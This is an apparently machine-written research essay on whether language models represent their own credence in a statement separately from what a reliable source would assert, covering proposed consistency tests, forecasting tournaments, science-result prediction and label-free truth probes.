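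Reasoning before answering removed most of the problem. Three of the models wrote out the counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. As a result, they gave the original 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw them as a summary or as a sequence. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the sequence.

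One matching pair of probabilities isn't enough for the deflationary argument, because the two should also move together when new evidence arrives. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 both to the salt dissolving and to the chemist saying that it does. It is then given a test result that is twice as likely if the salt dissolves, which should raise both probabilities to 0.82. If the probability of the chemist's assertion rises only to 0.75, the earlier match was partly luck.

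The same issue complicates experiments that change a credence by altering activations. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the estimate that a sequence of tosses would have produced. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of that change remained, compared with 42% when the model had read a real sequence. Qwen3.8 27B kept an installed estimate about as well as one formed from real tosses. Researchers who alter a supposed truth variable should therefore check how the model responds to further evidence, as well as its immediate output.

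### Asking the model both questions

The most direct test of the argument is to ask one model both "Is p true?" and "Would a perfectly reliable source say p?" for each statement p, then compare the two answers. Two literature searches found no study that did this.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) has the closest design. Models predicted their own behaviour, then answered the same questions about capable AI agents in general. The general answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well as its answers about itself (scores of 0.28 and 0.24), so changing the subject of the question made little difference. However, the questions were about behaviour, not whether a statement was true.

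A first version of the test could use a few hundred statements about which the model is genuinely unsure. Their truth shouldn't depend on whether a reliable source exists, which rules out the destroyed archive. Each question should go in a separate conversation, in several wordings, with some control questions. If the model's credence that the salt dissolves is 0.7, a coherent model should answer as follows:

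| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Does the salt dissolve? | 0.7 |
| Would a perfectly reliable chemist say that it dissolves? | 0.7 |
| Would she say that it doesn't dissolve? | 0.3 |
| Would a chemist who is right nine times in ten say that it dissolves? | 0.66 |
| Would a lamp be on if it lights up exactly when the salt dissolves? | 0.7 |

The third question detects a model that tends to say yes regardless of content. The lamp has no opinions, so if the model's probability for the lamp differs from 0.7 by as much as its probability for the chemist does, the extra step of reasoning is a more likely cause than anything about sources. Researchers should also ask the first question twice. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) used a similar control when measuring how an expert's answer changed models' confidence. Asking again without an expert changed their ratings by no more than 0.13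 points.

Averaging the differences between the two answers could hide real gaps, because positive and negative gaps could cancel out. In the earlier example of ten statements, every gap was 0.2 in size but the average was zero. Averaging the absolute differences would instead make chance variation look like a real gap. With 100 yes-or-no samples for each question and a true probability of 0.7 for both, the average absolute difference would be about 0.05, even though the true difference is zero.

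A better method is to measure both answers twice, in independent batches. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two measurements of the model's credence, and y₁ and y₂ those of its predicted assertion. The squared size of the typical gap is then:

G² = average over statements of (y₁ − x₁)(y₂ − x₂)

Chance errors in separate batches tend to cancel in the product, but a real gap has the same sign in both batches. For the ten statements, G² would be about 0.04 and G about 0.2.

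If G is larger than it is for two wordings of the same question, the model may doubt that the source is reliable, or it may be incoherent. Researchers could distinguish these by asking the model how likely the source would be to assert p if p were true, and if p were false. *Assertion and Belief* contains estimates of this kind. In one model, a speaker who knew a statement was true asserted it with probability 0.92, and one who knew it was false did so with probability 0.01. A coherent model with those expectations and a credence of 0.7 in p should give a probability of 0.65 that the source asserts p. An answer near 0.65 would reflect a view about how people speak, whereas an answer of 0.5 would suggest incoherence.

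A small G wouldn't show which estimate came first. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a hypothetical chatbot from 1543, trained on church texts, that rejects heliocentrism because the Pope rejects it. If the chatbot also considered the Pope perfectly reliable, its two answers would match because it had copied one from the other. Adding astronomical evidence to both questions would help only if the chatbot gave that evidence some weight against the Pope's word.

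Researchers should run the test with and without written reasoning. A model that reasons first may notice that a perfectly reliable chemist says yes exactly when the salt dissolves, and then give its own credence as the answer to both questions. That would show it can follow the deflationary argument, but its answers without reasoning would be better evidence of whether its two estimates already agreed.

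## Cases where models know more than any writer

If models never had better estimates than the best experts, a developer could use a probe that tracked expert opinion as though it tracked truth, and lose very little. There is now a fair amount of evidence, of uneven quality, that some models do better than experts on some questions. Such a model may already have the better credence when it finishes reading the question, in which case a probe might find that credence in the activations. Or it may start with no better idea than anyone else and reach the answer through hours of searching, calculating and checking.

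### Forecasts of public events

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

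Groups with similar average scores can still make different forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were only 1.25 points apart. On the questions the bots won, their forecasts may have reflected information the professionals lacked, though some of those wins were probably luck.

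ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records at this kind of prediction. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the comparison relies on extrapolating from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally make them accurate. (Good Judgment produces superforecasts for clients, so it has an interest in the result.)

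On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters also see the current price on a prediction market, and copying the price is a good strategy. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the records of 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. According to Good Judgment, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. A market price summarizes what traders think, so a system that copies it is reporting their opinion. These questions therefore give little evidence that any model had a credence nobody else had.

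The bots also do a lot of work before they answer. Metaculus gives its own bots a summary of recent news and asks them, before they give a probability, to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, considers this capacity for research the main advantage of AI forecasters, since they can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, whose agent once read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a question. The officials who compiled those results knew what was in them, but few rival forecasters could have read them. The agent was pooling evidence from many writers after seeing the question, so a probe on its activations before the search would have missed that evidence.

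Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He considers it an open problem whether they can also make conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Results that nobody has published

Predictions of scientific results can provide cleaner evidence, because a model can't look up an experiment that nobody has reported. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), models did better than neuroscientists at telling a study's original abstract from a version with a different result. The models did no written reasoning. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) explains that a model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text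 is given the model's predictions. In one example, the original had a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered version 2.173.

This is good evidence that the models already contained the information when they were given the text. But they were predicting what researchers write after seeing their data. A researcher who has just finished an experiment is close to an ideal source about its result, so a model's estimate of the result and its prediction of the report should nearly agree, as the deflationary argument implies. The experts the models outperformed had not seen the data. It is also unclear how much understanding the task requires, since models trained on text written backwards also did very well.

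In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials in 70 survey experiments, then predicted the experiments' effects by comparing the simulated answers across conditions. If 54% of simulated people support a policy after reading one message and 50% after reading another, the predicted effect is 4 percentage points, although none of the simulated people has any opinion about the effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as that of human forecasters, and remained accurate for unpublished studies. A model's predictions about many sources can therefore reveal knowledge that no single source would assert.

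Other comparisons with specialists are closer. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues found that GPT-4 tied with the combined forecasts of 119 experts, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.87. In *SciPredict* (2026), some models without web access predicted experiments in the natural sciences marginally better than human experts, but the experts were much better at judging which of their own answers to rely on. They were right 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5% on those they considered unpredictable, while the models showed no comparable ability to tell the two apart. A model's average advantage is therefore of limited use to a developer who can't tell which of its credences to trust.

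Newer tests use stronger models. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 16 private tasks based on 260 unpublished laboratory experiments. The agents had to rank the experiments by result, for example by ordering combinations of solvent and base by product yield. Twelve of the 13 agent setups did significantly better than a random order. That shows some knowledge of results that no published text contained, but a competent chemist's guess would also beat a random order.

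On the benchmark's 100 public tasks, the agents' rankings agreed with one another (0.52) more than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared assumptions that an outcome rises or falls steadily as some property changes. Chemists probably use many of the same rules of thumb, so the agents' estimates may have been close to what a typical chemist would say. GPT-6 Astra took 4.8 times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium effort but did not do detectably better, and some agents replaced accurate early rankings with worse ones.

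Reasoning helped more with machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), models read a proposed change to a program and predicted its new score before anyone saw the result. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of 269 ideas. The real outcomes explained 35% of the variation in its predictions at the lowest reasoning setting and 49% at the highest, so much of its ability was present with little reasoning. It underestimated large changes, so its predictions would need correcting before anyone used them as credences.

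### Imitators that beat their teachers

In 2024, Zhang and co-authors trained models to predict the moves in chess games between people whose ratings were below a fixed limit. When the models always or nearly always chose the move to which they gave the highest probability, those trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 played better than anyone whose games they had learned from.

Suppose that in some position 40% of players choose the best move and the rest split evenly among six bad ones. A model that imitates them perfectly gives probability 0.4 to the best move and 0.1 to each of the others. If it samples from those probabilities, it plays the position as badly as they do. If it always picks the likeliest move, it gets the position right every time. It will beat all of the players if they make mistakes in different positions. The effect depends on that variety, and the model with a limit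 of 1500 didn't surpass its players.

The chess model can win by picking the most popular move, without estimating which move is best. A model that uses only source variables can therefore outperform every source it learned from, so better performance alone doesn't show that a model has a truth variable. The chess model also needed very little calculation, unlike forecasting bots, which run long searches.

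### Proofs

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, along with a more general version of it. Alpöge guided the approach, and the two produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community confirmed the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), someone else announced a proof of the general version, made without AI, the same day.

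Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude's credence in it before starting on the proof need not have differed from theirs. Nobody had a proof, and finding one took long reasoning and checking. Once the checker accepted the proof, anyone who trusted the checker could be as confident as Claude.

Expert opinion was less reliable about matrix multiplication. Many researchers expected the number of arithmetic operations required to grow with the size of the matrices at an exponent of 2. An OpenAI system proved that the exponent is 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Before the proof, a probe that tracked those researchers' opinion would have given the wrong answer. Whether a truth probe would have done better depends on when the model's credence moved away from theirs. If it moved only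 during the proof, a truth probe would have found no difference beforehand. Researchers could settle this for future problems by asking the model for a probability before it starts work and at intervals while it works.

In December, Anthropic posted a paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the paper constructs a counterexample and that a formal version passed computer checks. A developer doesn't need to know whether the model was estimating the truth or an expert's opinion to verify results like these, because the computer check is the same in either case. Forecasts and laboratory predictions can't be checked this way until the outcome is known.

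### Using questions that people can't answer

Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search, proposed in 2022 that questions beyond human knowledge could help locate a model's own beliefs. The proposal is mainly about future models that know much more than people do. Burns thought that models at the time might represent only something like "what a human would say".

The proposal assumes that a model has only a few truth-like features, meaning internal quantities that take opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. Features such as "this is true" and "a person would say this" help predict many kinds of text, while "Bill Gates would say this" rarely helps unless the text involves Gates. Researchers would search for one truth-like feature without using labels, then for another that differs from it, until they had a complete list. If the list had eight entries,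 three well-chosen yes-or-no questions could be enough to identify the right one. Burns expected to need between one and three.

Suppose only two features are left, one for the model's own belief and one for what a human would say. Researchers could then tell them apart, without knowing the correct answers, by testing both on questions that the model can answer but no human can. The feature for human opinion should be close to 50%, while the feature for the model's belief should be much closer to 0% or 100%.

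People can also be confident about things they don't know, as the matrix multiplication case shows. When a commenter raised this problem, Burns replied that researchers can pick questions on which people have no real opinion. That seems right, but the test detects confidence, and a model might also represent the answers of a crank or prophet who is certain about everything.

Another commenter disputed that there would be only a few candidates. Suppose a model has a separate activation for each fact, which is 1 when a text asserts the fact, −1 when the text denies it, and 0 otherwise. Any probe that gives each activation a weight of 1 or −1 will give a statement and its negation opposite scores, so it passes the consistency test perfectly. With three facts there are 2³ = 8 such probes, and with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Only one is right about every fact, but they are all equally confident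 about every fact, so looking for a feature near 50/50 wouldn't eliminate any.

The commenter considered this exact arrangement unlikely, but expected real models to do something similar with *groups* of facts, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. Twenty groups would allow about a million combinations of signs, but knowing whether one statement in each group is true would be enough to fix all twenty. The problem becomes serious if some group contains only statements that people can't check, which is where the developer most needs help.

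Another commenter replied that the number of features a model can compute grows only modestly with its size. But a probe can use any direction in the activations, including ones the model never uses. A defender of Burns could therefore also require that changing a feature changes the model's other answers in sensible ways. This would probably remove most of the accidental candidates, but not features that represent the opinions of people whom it is useful for the model to simulate.

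### When the simulated agent isn't human

Farquhar and colleagues object that the agents a model simulates don't have to be human. A very capable model might have a detailed representation of another very capable AI, which would be confident about the same difficult questions. Burns's 50/50 test distinguishes a model from people who know less than it does, so the test would fail here.

The model might even represent an agent that agrees with it about everything except the one point a researcher is asking about. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this may sound perverse, but they give a good reason to expect it. When thinking carefully about whether a salt dissolves, it helps to imagine in detail what else would be true if one's view were wrong. A model that reasons this way might construct the kind of agent that would mislead the probe.

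They found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents they simulate, and said a demonstration of this would change their minds. Without one, they thought there was about a 70% chance that label-free consistency methods in general wouldn't directly help align AI systems.

Their objection is strongest if the aim is to find out what the model itself believes. It matters less to a developer who only wants correct answers. If the simulated agent is truthful and has the same information as the model, its credences match the model's, so mistaking one for the other doesn't make the answers less accurate. If the agent is wrong about some things, the mistake reduces accuracy only on those questions.

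If the model's credences are calibrated even among statements on which the agent disagrees, replacing the model's credence c with the agent's credence a adds (a − c)² to the expected squared error. Suppose the two agree on 999 questions out of 1,000, and on the last one the model's credence is 0.95 and the agent's is 0.05. Using the agent's credences adds 0.81 to the expected error on that question, but only 0.00081 to the average over all 1,000. A random check of 100 questions has a 10% chance of including the one on which they disagree.

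A developer can probably tolerate a wrong answer about an obscure salt, but a probe that is wrong about whether someone has stolen the diamond has failed at its only important task. So an excellent average score shouldn't reassure a developer much when a few answers matter far more than the others.

### A test on resolved forecasts

Researchers could use forecasts to check whether a model knows more than the experts it can simulate. They would ask the model how likely each future event is and what probability the best human expert would give it. They would then wait for the outcomes and look only at events for which the two answers differ.

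Suppose there is a large group of events to which the model gives 0.85, while predicting that the expert would say 0.60. The Brier score is another name for the average squared error of a set of forecasts, so lower scores are better. If 85% of the events happen, the scores are:

Model's own forecast: 0.85 × 0.15² + 0.15 × 0.85² = 0.1275

Predicted expert's forecast: 0.85 × 0.40² + 0.15 × 0.60² = 0.19

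The difference is 0.0625, or 0.25², as the cost formula requires. Other outcomes would support different conclusions:

| Events that happen | Score for 0.85 | Score for 0.60 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.1275 | 0.19 | The model has information that it doesn't expect the expert to have |
| 72.5% | 0.215 | 0.215 | The model's extra information is worth about half of what it assumes |
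| 60% | 0.3025 | 0.24 | The model is overconfident, and its prediction of the expert is the better forecast |

Equal scores wouldn't mean that the model knows nothing extra. If it had no information beyond the predicted expert's, and that expert was calibrated, 60% of the events would happen. If 72.5% happened instead, a forecaster who always averaged the model's 0.85 and the expert's 0.60 would score about 0.199 and beat both. The events might also be a mixture, with half from subjects where 0.85 is correct and half from subjects where 0.60 is. Sorting the events by subject could reveal this, but the overall scores couldn't.

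The 0.60 is only the model's prediction of the expert's credence, and it could be wrong. If real experts also said 0.85, the prediction would be too low, and the model's own estimate would be no better than theirs. Researchers therefore need real experts' forecasts of the same events, which tournaments like those run by Metaculus already collect. They should also keep market prices out of the prompt, since a model might weight the price above its own estimate.

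The number of events needed to compare the model's estimate with its prediction of the expert's depends on the gap between the two. If the events are independent and the gap is 0.25, about 33 are enough for the difference in scores to be twice its standard error. If the model assigns 0.85 and predicts that the expert would assign 0.80, the comparison needs more than 800. Ten questions about the same election would provide much less evidence than ten separate events.

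Researchers could run the test when the model answers immediately, after it reasons, and after it searches for news. If the gap appears only after the search, the model found its extra information there, and a probe on its first reading of the question would miss it. If the gap is there from the start and 85% of the events happen, the same events can test a truth probe. A probe with outputs near 0.60 is probably tracking the predicted expert, while one with outputs near 0.85 is tracking either the model's own credence or an equally well-informed agent's. The difference between those last two doesn't matter on these events.
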